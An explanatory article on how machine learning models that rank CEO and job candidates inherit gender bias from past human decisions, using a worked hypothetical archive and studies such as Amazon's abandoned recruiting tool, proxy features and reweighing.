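# How machine learning models inherit human bias: the example of ranking CEO candidates

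## What does it mean for a model to inherit human bias?

A company choosing its next chief executive can train a machine learning model on the profiles of past executives and use it to rank the candidates. Because most past chief executives were men, the model may rank men at the top, above equally able women. Researchers call this inherited bias because the model learned a pattern in earlier human decisions from the data and repeats it in its ranking, although nobody wrote a rule that prefers men.

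Machine learning builds a program, called a model, by fitting it to past cases, which make up the training data. Each case has features, the recorded facts about a person that the model may use, such as years of experience or number of employers. Each case also has a label, the outcome the model learns to predict, which here is whether a board appointed the person CEO. Training adjusts the model until its predictions from the features come close to the labels. The model can then turn a new candidate's features into a numerical score that estimates her chance of appointment. Sorting the candidates by score gives the ranking.

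A hypothetical archive holds records of 1,000 executives, 800 men and 200 women. Boards appointed 160 of the men (one in five) and 20 of the women (one in ten).

### Accurate and unfair at once

Statistical bias is systematic error in an estimate, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. Social bias is a systematic disadvantage to a social group. A model can have either without the other.

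Suppose the men and women in the example archive were equally able, but boards appointed 20% of the men and 10% of the women. A crude model that gives every man a score of 0.20 and every woman a score of 0.10 has no statistical bias as a forecast of the boards' decisions, but it ranks all 800 men above all 200 women. A model that overestimates every candidate's chances by five percentage points does have a statistical bias, but it ranks the candidates in the same order as accurate forecasts would.

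In the first case, the problem is that the label records whom a board appointed, while the company wants to know who would run it well. If boards hold women to a higher standard, a model that predicts appointments accurately has learned to do the same.

Bilokha, Cheng and Hasan (2026), in *Recipes for Success*, trained models of this kind on real careers. Their data cover executives at US firms from 2001 to 2018, including 342 women and 4,457 men who became CEO of a listed company for the first time. They trained separate models for women and men on 131 features and tested them on data from 2016 to 2018, which they had kept out of the training data. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted appointments in the test period well, with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen appointee above a randomly chosen executive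 who was not appointed, so guessing yields 0.5. When the researchers put both sexes into one model, women had on average a lower chance of selection than men with similar records, and the woman had the higher chance in only about 24% of comparisons.

They also estimated that under a common standard, the number of women the model selected in the test years would rise from 57 to 92, while the number of men would stay at 884. This probably overstates the practical effect, because the calculation does not hold the number of posts fixed. A real firm that appoints one of the additional women cannot also give that post to a man. The starting figure of 57 is also a prediction. Boards actually gave 79 women in the test data a first appointment, and the increase from 79 to 92 is much smaller. A career database also omits much that directors know about a candidate.

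### Women among chief executives in 2026

*Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026* (Lake, 2026) reports that 55 women lead companies in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest US companies by revenue. The share of these companies led by women was 7.4% in 2020. In October, *If you take your foot off the pedal at all* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the number of women at 56, or 11.2%.

The share of women is lower on other lists. *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that women lead 34 companies, or 6.8%, on the Global 500, which ranks the largest companies in the world. It notes that American women often lead smaller companies than men do, and that many of these companies are too small to make the global list. According to HR Dive, the 2026 report of Corporate Women Directors International found women leading 215 of 3,222 blue-chip companies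 worldwide, or 6.7%. *1000대 기업 여성 CEO 3.3% 그쳐…66%는 오너家* (Kwon, 2026) reports that 47 of the 1,412 chief executives at South Korea's 1,000 largest companies, or 3.3%, were women, and that 31 of these women belonged to the family that owned the company.

A model trained on all sitting CEOs would learn from a more male record than one trained on recent appointments. Women held 48 of the CEO posts at S&P 500 companies in 2025, just under 10%, but they took 11 of the 64 posts that changed hands in 2024, or 17%, according to WIA Report's *Report Finds Women CEOs Are Just as* (2025).

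None of these percentages measures discrimination. In the example archive, 20 of the 180 appointees are women, or 11%, about the same share as in the Fortune 500. Women made up a fifth of the executives in the archive, and boards appointed them at half the rate of men. But boards that treated men and women equally would also appoint 11% women if women made up 11% of the executives they chose from.

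The conclusion therefore depends on who was in the running, and there is no agreed way to count them. Rogelberg puts women's share of C-suite posts (the top executive jobs) at about 30%, while HR Dive reports 21% worldwide. In the much broader pool that Bilokha and colleagues used, with one entry per executive per year, women account for 11.9% of the entries and 7.1% of the first appointments. That is about 12.5 appointments per 10,000 entries for women and 22.1 for men. At the men's rate, boards would have appointed about 604 women instead of 342, and men would still have taken 88% of the posts. On this crude count, the small share of women in the pool explains most of the distance from parity, but women in the pool were still appointed at a much lower rate than men. Some of that difference may reflect experience, which the count ignores.

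*Underrepresentation of Women CEOs*, by He and Whited, finds that the candidate pool matters even more. The study covers CEO successions at major US companies from 2001 to 2019. It counts each firm's past and current executives and directors as candidates, and a wider version adds executives of industry peers. Because women can't be randomly assigned to CEO posts, He and Whited built an economic model of the board's choice with three possible causes of the gap: a difference in productivity, a dislike of female CEOs, and the cost of finding a woman where few are available. When they fitted the model to the data, scarcity was the main cause. When they removed scarcity from the model, its boards preferred women, and women's share of CEO posts rose above 50%.

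That result depends on the structure of the model, which takes the candidate pool as given. Executives reach the pool through earlier promotions, which may also involve discrimination, and He and Whited place the problem further down the job ladder. Other evidence points to a gap at the final step as well. Steve Kaplan and Morten Sørensen found that women score as high as men on the four factors that determine who becomes a CEO but are 28% less likely to be hired when those factors are held constant, according to Chicago Booth's *How Community Helped a Leader Seize Opportunity at a Challenging Time*. Kaplan thought that discrimination, women's own choices or both could explain the gap.

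In a Swedish study, *What prevents women from reaching the top*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg (2022) wrote that they could not separate the effects of job preferences, leadership skills and discrimination. Only 9% of the women in their sample reported gender discrimination at work, which they considered too few to directly explain such a large gender gap. They found it more plausible that women who expect discrimination invest less in their careers. If so, discrimination shapes the pool of candidates long before a board chooses a CEO, and a record of appointments would not show it.

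Some measures compare how a system treats the candidates in its pool, regardless of the pool's make-up. The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates that the system recommends. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A system that copied the boards in the example archive would have selection rates of 20% for men and 10% for women. The impact ratio for women would therefore be 0.5, well under the 0.8 that US employment practice uses as a threshold. These measures don't show whether the two groups were equally qualified. A paired test controls for qualifications by submitting two applications that are identical except for a sign of gender or race, such as the name, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that sign.

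### Where human choices enter

People make decisions at every stage of producing and using the ranking. Past boards chose whom to appoint. Someone then chose which cases to collect, perhaps only the executives who got the job or perhaps the runners-up too. Developers decide what the model should predict, and ranking candidates by their likelihood of appointment can produce a quite different order from ranking them by predicted company profits. A designer decides whether the directors see ten names in order or an unsorted group. Finally, the directors may treat the list as one opinion among several or simply interview the top three.

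Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum drew up an early classification of such faults in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a computer system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly, so that a random error does not count, and neither does a systematic error that treats nobody unfairly. They divided bias by its origin:

- Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions and exists before anyone builds the system. The boards' preference for men belongs here, as does the mostly male set of résumés from which Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool learned.
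- Technical bias comes from the limits and design of the technology. If a screen has room for ten names and the program breaks ties by the order of the archive, the eleventh candidate loses out for no reason to do with merit.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed. A ranking tool built for oil companies could show it when a hospital group takes it over.

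Suresh and Guttag (2019) make finer distinctions in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. They name seven sources of harm, which can overlap, from data collection through to the model's use. The right-hand column applies each one to ranking CEO candidates.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | In the CEO example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world correctly, and the world itself leads to a harmful model | Boards did appoint mostly men |
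| Representation bias | The sample holds too few members of a group for the model to work well on them | The model has only 20 appointed women to learn from |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters, or its quality differs between groups | Appointment stands in for ability |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for which the same fact means different things | Professional networks predict women's appointments much better than men's |
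| Learning bias | The choice of model or training goal widens the gaps between groups | A very compact model keeps the common male career pattern and drops the rarer female one |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success hides poor results for a group | Good overall accuracy on a mostly male test set conceals errors about women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | A tool for widening the search becomes the means of rejecting candidates |

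The entry on aggregation comes from Bilokha and colleagues. They found that all six of their measures of social connections ranked among the twenty best predictors for women, but only one did for men. The best predictor for men was the number of firms that had employed them.

Historical bias is the hardest of the seven to resolve by technical means, because the data contain no mistake to correct. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the framework, illustrates this with image search. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 CEOs in 2018, and the question is whether 5% of the image results for "CEO" should therefore show women. The paper leaves the answer to the people affected by the results, and notes that it may conflict with the data even when the data reflect the world perfectly.

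The classification matters because a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She suspects that the training data includes too few women, so she adds more records of female patients, and the model improves. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings to predict from résumés whether job applicants are suitable. It rarely rates women as suitable, so he also collects many more examples of women. His model doesn't improve, because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones and reinforce the same pattern.

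## How does a record of past CEOs teach a model to rank men first?

Suppose half the men and half the women in the example archive are strong executives, who would run a company well, and the rest are weak. Boards preferred strong candidates to weak ones, but at each level of ability they appointed women at half the rate of men.

| Group | Executives | Appointed CEO | Appointment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
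| Strong men | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Strong women | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Weak men | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Weak women | 100 | 5 | 5% |

A developer trains a model on this archive to predict whether a candidate was appointed, using only the candidate's gender and strength. No real archive records strength so cleanly, but the example uses a perfect measure of ability so that any bias in the model's scores must come from the boards' decisions.

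### What training rewards

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is squared loss, which is the square of the difference between a person's label and the model's score for that person. The label is 1 for an executive whom a board appointed CEO and 0 for everyone else.

The 100 strong women have identical features, so the model must give them all the same score, s. Fifteen of them have the label 1 and 85 have the label 0, so their total loss is 15(1 − s)² + 85s². Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives 200s = 30, so the loss is smallest at s = 0.15, where it equals 12.75. Giving these women 0.30, the score that fits equally strong men, would raise the loss to 15. Under the loss the developer chose, scoring strong women the same as equally strong men is therefore an error, which training corrects by lowering the women's score toward 0.15.

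The same calculation gives 0.30 for strong men, 0.10 for weak men and 0.05 for weak women. In general, the best score is P(appointed | features), the share of people with those features whom boards appointed. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a general version of this for squared loss and for logistic loss, the other common choice. As a model approaches the lowest loss achievable with knowledge of both the features and the group, its scores approach the true rates within each group, a property called calibration. If the groups' overall rates differ, their average scores must differ too. Liu and colleagues point out that calibration is a weak guarantee, because a model that gives everyone their group's average is also calibrated, like the crude model that scored every man 0.20 and every woman 0.10.

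The model ranks men first because boards appointed women at a lower rate than equally able men. The male majority in the archive does not affect this result. If boards had appointed 30% of the strong women and 10% of the weak ones, the archive would contain 160 male and 40 female CEOs. Four in five CEOs would still be men, but the model would give equally able men and women the same score. The model can learn the lower rate for women only because the archive includes the people boards passed over.

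*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that models can pick up bias in the same way when they predict other human judgments, such as managers' assessments of their staff or customers' ratings. Predicting how well a company later performed would be a different task, with its own difficulties.

A London medical school had this problem in the 1980s. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote a program that used past admissions data to choose applicants for interview. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*, the school made it the main method of initial screening after its choices matched the admissions panel's 90–95% of the time. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the program was meant to save work and that people hoped it would also remove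 inconsistencies in selection. In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program unfairly discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The commission held an inquiry, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). A program that copied a biased panel would also match its choices, so the high match rate didn't show that the program was fair.

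### From a difference in rates to an all-male shortlist

A company now uses the model to rank twenty new candidates, ten strong men and ten strong women. The model scores each man 0.30 and each woman 0.15, so the top ten are all men.

If boards behaved as they had in the past, they would appoint an average of 3 of these men and 1.5 of these women. Women would be a third of the appointees, but a shortlist of the ten highest scorers includes none. The shortlist would be the same even if boards had appointed 29% of strong women instead of 15%, because it depends only on which candidates score higher, not on how much higher they score.

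Whether a shortlist includes women depends on its length. If the company ranked the whole archive, the 400 strong men would come first, followed by the 100 strong women, the 400 weak men and the 100 weak women. A shortlist of 500 would contain every strong executive and nobody else, but a shortlist of 400 or fewer would contain no women. A company looking for one chief executive will shortlist far fewer than 400 people, so its list will contain only men.

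*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) separates the disparity a system inherits from the disparity its cut-off adds. In its example, a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. Gender is the only feature, so a model accurately scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.50, so it hires all the men and none of the women. The gap is now 100 percentage points, of which 2 come from the earlier decisions and 98 from the cut-off.

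On the slate of twenty, the same arithmetic gives 15 points from the boards and 85 from the sorting. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that the added part calls for more regulatory oversight because it comes from using an automated system. They also note that a cut-off can shrink a disparity. In the example archive, a cut-off of 0.12 would admit every strong executive, male or female, and reject every weak one.

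The example excludes women completely only because it is so simple. Real profiles have many features, so scores vary within each sex and some women score higher than some men. But on these figures, a strong female candidate still needs a further credential that doubles her chance of appointment to score as high as a strong male candidate without it.

If boards had favored men more strongly, even weak men would outrank strong women. Let r be the rate at which boards appoint women, divided by their rate for equally able men. A strong woman then scores 0.30 × r and a weak man scores 0.10, so the weak man ranks higher whenever r is below one third. For instance, if boards had appointed only 9% of strong women, all 800 men would rank above all 200 women, even though the model has exact information about who is strong.

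The threshold is one third because boards appointed weak men at a third of the rate of strong men. If they had appointed 20% of weak men, the threshold would be two thirds, and the existing halved rate for women would put weak men above strong women. It takes less discrimination against women to produce that ranking when boards appoint weak and strong men at similar rates.

### Research on bias amplification

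Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output shows a larger difference between groups than its training data does. The term comes from work on images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and the person performing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions on new pictures. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%.

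These cases are more striking than most. Amplification averaged about 5 percentage points across the 212 activities, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was 7.2 points for activities that already leaned heavily towards one sex.

One cause is that a model often has to give a single answer. Where the evidence leaves doubt, the model picks the more common answer every time, so that answer appears more often in the predictions than in the data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when three quarters of the cases belong to one class and the features separate the classes only weakly, even the most accurate classifier possible puts nearly every case in the larger class. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that for a calibrated classifier that always picks the most likely class, this amplification cannot exceed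 the classifier's average error, so a perfect classifier adds none.

A yes-or-no model of the example archive would show the same effect. Every score is below 0.50, so the model would predict that boards appoint nobody, and it would be correct for 82% of the executives. That prediction doesn't help a company that needs a CEO. Ranking by score produces names, but small differences in score then determine who gets the few places.

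In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky refine the earlier measure by separating two effects that it mixed together. A person's gender may distort the prediction of the task, or the task may distort the prediction of gender. Only the first matters for ranking executives. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated scoring of English language learners, measures this first effect as the gap between groups in the model's decisions minus the gap in the data. For the slate of twenty, that is 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85.

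*BRIDGE the Gap* also traces amplification to two kinds of error: too many high scores for one group and too many low scores for the other. On average, the shortlist from the slate includes seven men boards would not have appointed and leaves out 1.5 women they would have.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used controlled experiments to test when models amplify the bias in their training data. The strength of the amplification varied with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. It occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model was supposed to predict. This is worrying for executive search, because a profile usually reveals gender, directly or through proxies, far more clearly than it reveals who would run a company well.

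Removing amplification doesn't remove the bias in the data. Zhao and colleagues added constraints that kept the gender ratio of the predictions close to that of the training set, which cut average amplification by 40.5% in the activity task and by 47.5% in a second task, with almost no loss of performance. But the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that succeeds on this measure still reproduces the disparities in its data. A system that selected 30% of strong men and 15% of strong women would have an impact ratio of 0.5 even with no amplification.

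Models don't always amplify the bias in their training data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the base version of the language model OLMo 7B portrayed women in many occupations even less often than its training text did. Versions with further training on instructions showed substantially more women in most occupations.

A hiring model can affect disadvantaged groups differently. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They trained a conventional model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and used it to choose whom to interview. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the firm's recruiters had selected but only 4.2% of the model's selections, while the share of women rose. The recruiters had biases of their own, so a model can inherit some bias from past outcomes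 and still select a larger share of women than they did.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a hiring model that learned to prefer men is Amazon's recruiting tool. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to review job applicants' résumés. A team in Edinburgh wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates. The tool rated people from one to five stars, and one source said the company wanted to give the tool 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire them.

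The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not treating men and women equally for software developer and other technical jobs.

The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the particular terms it had found as neutral, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways.

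Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope for the project. Bias was one reason, but the tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described its results as almost random.

Most of this account comes from five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. They said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems but said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a version of the story from the same day, does not include this denial and reports that Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to workplace diversity and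 equality.

The case is limited evidence about the cause of the bias because Dastin does not report what label the models learned to predict. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, the models may have copied recruiters' preferences, as in the example archive. If the models instead scored résumés by their similarity to earlier ones, the mostly male pool of applicants could have been enough to produce the bias. Dastin also does not say how much the word "women's" lowered a rating.

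Amazon continued to pursue automated screening. ERE's *Why is Amazon encouraging recruiters to resign* (2022) describes a leaked memo about a later tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. Amazon writes on its website that for some types of roles it uses machine learning to move candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and that the tool does this fairly. Recruiters review all other applications.

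### Different features predict men's and women's appointments

In the example archive, boards looked for the same quality in everyone but appointed fewer women. The careers that Bilokha and colleagues studied suggest that real boards also judge men and women by different criteria.

The data come from BoardEx, a database of executives and directors, and contain 273,091 yearly entries for women and about 2 million for men. Few of these entries end in an appointment, so the researchers added synthetic examples of appointees to the training data but not to the test data. They compared ten types of model for each sex. A random forest worked best for women. For men, they preferred a boosted linear model, which adds up many simple linear predictors.

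Even the better predictions were too inaccurate to give a usable list of future CEOs. In the test data, the random forest picked out 54% of the women whom boards later appointed, but it also flagged about 5% of the entries for other women. Because appointments are rare, this meant roughly 75 false alarms for each correct prediction.

For women, the two strongest predictors of becoming CEO were the variety and the length of their experience in upper management. The third was betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in a professional network. Women who became CEOs averaged the 78th percentile of executives on this measure, while other women averaged the 43rd. Men who became CEOs also averaged higher than other men, at the 57th percentile compared with the 32nd, but betweenness was a much weaker predictor for men. The two upper-management measures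 ranked only 15th and 17th among the predictors for men.

Part of the contrast may come from the method, since different types of model produced the two lists. But Bilokha and colleagues also fitted a single logistic regression to both sexes and tested whether features had the same weight for men and women. They found statistically significant differences in the weights for two of the network measures and for the variety of upper-management experience.

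The researchers then applied each model to the other sex. The men's model identified 71% of the women who had become CEOs, while the women's model identified only 30% of the men who had. They conclude that women face a higher bar. The comparison is less clear, however, because the men's model flags candidates of either sex more readily and will therefore find more CEOs in both groups. In the test data, it flagged 19% of the men whom boards did not appoint, while the women's model flagged 5% of the women they did not appoint.

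In another test, the researchers replaced the network position of each woman who had become a CEO with the average for the women who had not. The share of these women that the model identified as CEOs fell from 89% to 34%. The model therefore relies heavily on network position, but the test does not show that a better network would get a woman appointed. The researchers caution that network position may partly reflect things the data do not record.

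A company that fits one model to both sexes therefore has to decide whether to let a feature's weight depend on gender. If it does, the model can learn the separate standards boards apply to men and women, including the extra evidence they seem to want from women. Otherwise, the model will mostly learn the standard applied to men, because men account for 93% of the appointments.

The second option is not necessarily worse for women. The women who became CEOs had worked for about as many firms as the men had, and the number of firms was the best predictor for men. But the women averaged 23 years of professional experience and the men 37, so a model that rewarded long careers would rank the women lower. It would also give less credit to a woman whose main strength was her network, even though boards have often appointed women like her.

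## Does deleting gender from the data remove the bias?

If a model ranks women lower because gender is one of its features, the obvious remedy is to delete gender from the training data. This works in the example archive as it stands, because strength is the only feature left. Boards appointed 135 of the 500 strong executives and 45 of the 500 weak ones, so the model scores every strong candidate 0.27 and every weak candidate 0.09, whatever their gender.

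Researchers call deleting gender from the data fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) explains that this generally fails to prevent discrimination, because other variables can reveal a person's group. Critics add that it can make predictions less accurate for every group. Deleting gender works in the archive only because the archive records nothing else about the executives.

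### A career break as a proxy

A proxy is a feature that carries information about gender without stating it. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the example of occupation. In many societies men and women tend to do different jobs, so a model that uses occupation can still learn historical patterns of gender bias.

Suppose the archive also records whether each executive has had a career break, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women have had none. Career breaks have nothing to do with ability, and boards paid no attention to them. A developer deletes gender and trains the model on strength and career breaks.

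| Strong executives | Men | Women | Appointed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 320 | 40 | 96 men, 6 women | 0.283 |
| Career break | 80 | 60 | 24 men, 9 women | 0.236 |

Among strong executives, 89% of those without a career break are men, compared with 57% of those with a break, so the model gives a higher score for an unbroken career. Each score is an average of the boards' appointment rates for strong men (0.30) and strong women (0.15), weighted by the share of each sex in the group. In effect, the model estimates how likely a candidate is to be a man and applies the boards' preference for men to that estimate.

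In a slate of ten strong men and ten strong women with the same pattern of breaks, eight men and four women fill the upper tier. A shortlist of ten drawn at random from that tier would contain 6.7 men and 3.3 women on average. That is much better for women than the all-male shortlist from the model that used gender. Deleting gender has removed the model's amplification of the original disparity, but the impact ratio is still 0.5, the same as the boards' own.

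A strong woman with an unbroken career now ties with the top men and ranks above a strong man who took a break.

Real systems can penalise career breaks directly. In *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (2023), Frermann, Njoto and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate CVs for six occupations. Changing the applicant's name from a man's to a woman's made no difference, but adding a gap for parental leave lowered the ratings in every occupation, for both fathers and mothers. Women's CVs are more likely to have such gaps, so even an equal penalty falls mostly on women.

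### How weak proxies combine

A career break is only a weak clue to a person's gender, but a profile contains many such clues. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit can't identify anyone's gender with much accuracy, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues.

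Suppose each of many facts is true of 60% of men and 40% of women, and the facts are independent of one another. Among equal numbers of men and women, a guess based on one fact is right 60% of the time. Guessing "man" when more than half of the facts are true of a person is right about 85% of the time with 25 facts and about 98% of the time with 100. With 100 facts, the average man has 60 and the average woman has 40, and few people are far enough from their group's average to be guessed wrong.

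If the archive recorded 100 facts like these, a strong man with 60 of them would score 0.30 and a strong woman with 40 would score 0.15, the same scores they would get if the developer had kept gender in the data. In real data, such facts overlap, so each new one adds less information about gender than in this example.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how well language models could infer gender from anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore as the résumés included more clues. The researchers added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. They graded the models' answers by F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 when the résumés listed only languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well,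 and 0.98 with hobbies too. The researchers chose stereotypical markers, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

Deleting the proxies as well is difficult. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* points out that developers can't always anticipate which features will reveal gender in combination. Many proxies are also qualifications. Bilokha and colleagues found that men who became CEOs had longer careers behind them than women who did, so length of experience reveals something about gender, though a company may also have good reason to consider it.

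### Deleting thousands of words

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) tested how much a company would have to delete from résumés to hide applicants' gender. The dataset held 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. The researchers paired men's résumés with women's that showed similar experience, education and skills, so that occupation would not reveal gender.

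A simple model based on word frequencies distinguished men's résumés from women's with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and web links lowered this to 0.78, and removing words such as "salesman" and "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made no difference. A more powerful language model reached 0.82 on the same stripped résumés.

The researchers then deleted the words that had helped this model most. Its AUC was 0.78 after 1,000 deletions, 0.72 after 10,000, and 0.54 after 40,000, which is close to guessing. They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants received a callback. Its performance began to decline only after the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7.

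These figures probably overstate how well deletion works. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender model after each round, and a retrained model could have learned to rely on clues that the first one did not use.

AI writing tools can also add clues to a candidate's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymised job-matching profiles, varying only the applicant's name. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. A simple classifier could still predict whether the original name was male or female, with 82.5% accuracy for résumés written by GPT-4o mini and 87.7% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

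The main clue to an applicant's gender was the choice between near-synonyms. In résumés with women's names, all the models favoured *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. In résumés with men's names, GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered form of the same word, and Gemini favoured *Profi*. Applicants can reduce the risk of revealing their gender this way by leaving their name out of the prompt.

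Leininger and colleagues caution that being able to infer gender from the remaining data is not evidence of discriminatory hiring. To discriminate, a model must also have learned to use that information, as it would from the boards' decisions in the archive.

### Do models use the clues that remain?

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for this in 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained models to predict each person's occupation from the biography, leaving out the first sentence because it named the occupation. Some models used all the remaining text, while others used a version with first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" deleted.

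With the full text, the simplest model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the model recognised. In general, the smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the models did at recognising women compared with men. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the type of model.

Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps and barely lowered overall accuracy, but some gaps remained very large, and the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, classifiers could identify gender from the stripped text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. Without the pronouns, a neural network predicting occupation gave more weight to the word "women".

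De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletions to the curtain that some orchestras use at auditions. The jury can't see the player but may still hear their shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

The labels in this study were people's stated occupations, so the gaps did not come from copying biased hiring decisions. Disparities also arose in data from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, even without demographic inputs. When a model is trained on biased decisions, clues to gender also help it predict those decisions.

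*Ethical Implications of AI Bias as a Result of Workforce Gender Imbalance* (Cheong, Lederman and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Australian bank UniBank, traced bias from human rankings into a model. Forty panellists at the University of Melbourne ranked real résumés for three jobs: data analyst (mostly men), finance officer (balanced) and recruitment officer (mostly women). Half the panellists saw the original names, and half saw the same résumés with men's and women's names swapped. The panellists were graduate students with hiring experience, although The Next Web's *Study shows how AI exacerbates recruitment bias against women* (2020) describes them as recruiters.

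Rank 1 was the best and rank 8 the worst. For data analyst and finance officer, men's résumés had an average rank of about 3.7 and women's about 5.3. For recruitment officer, women's résumés ranked better, with an average of 4.2 against 4.7 for men's.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression, which predicts a candidate's rank from a weighted sum of features, to the panel's choices. For finance officer, it placed the average man four places above a woman with average experience and education. Gender was one of the features, so the regression does not test blind screening. Cheong told The Next Web that the AI favoured men even without names because it followed historic hiring patterns. She gave the example of credit for continuous service, which disadvantages women who have taken time off to care for others. The career-break proxy works this way in the archive, but the regression can't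 confirm that it did so in the study.

Swapping the names gives better evidence about blind screening. For the data analyst job, men's résumés under women's names ranked 2.5 places above women's résumés under men's names. Hiding the names would not have removed this preference, because it depended on the content of the résumés. The men's résumés showed more relevant experience, so the preference may not have been bias. With only eight résumés for each job, any of these differences could be due to a few unusual candidates.

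### Reweighing the archive

Deleting gender also removes the information a developer needs to find and correct the bias, so other remedies keep gender in the training data and use it deliberately.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior board posts. They propose several ways to adjust such data before training. One of them, reweighing, makes some records count more than others without changing the records themselves. Each record's weight is the number of people of that sex who would have that outcome if sex and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number who actually have it. Software libraries such as Holistic AI's include the method.

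Women are 20% of the 1,000 executives in the example archive, and boards appointed 18% of all the executives. If gender and appointment were unrelated, 36 of the executives would be women who were appointed.

| Group | Actual number | Number expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed women | 20 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Appointed men | 160 | 144 | 0.9 |
| Women passed over | 180 | 164 | 0.91 |
| Men passed over | 640 | 656 | 1.025 |

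In training, an error about an appointed woman now counts twice as much as an error about an appointed man. The weighted appointment rate is 18% for both sexes. Among strong candidates, weighting changes the rate from 15% to about 26% for women and from 30% to about 27% for men.

That nearly closes the gap in scores, but if gender remains a feature, all ten strong men in the slate still rank above all ten strong women. If the developer uses gender to calculate the weights and then deletes it, the model can still use career breaks. Strong candidates score 0.272 without a break and 0.267 with one, and the same eight men and four women fill the upper tier.

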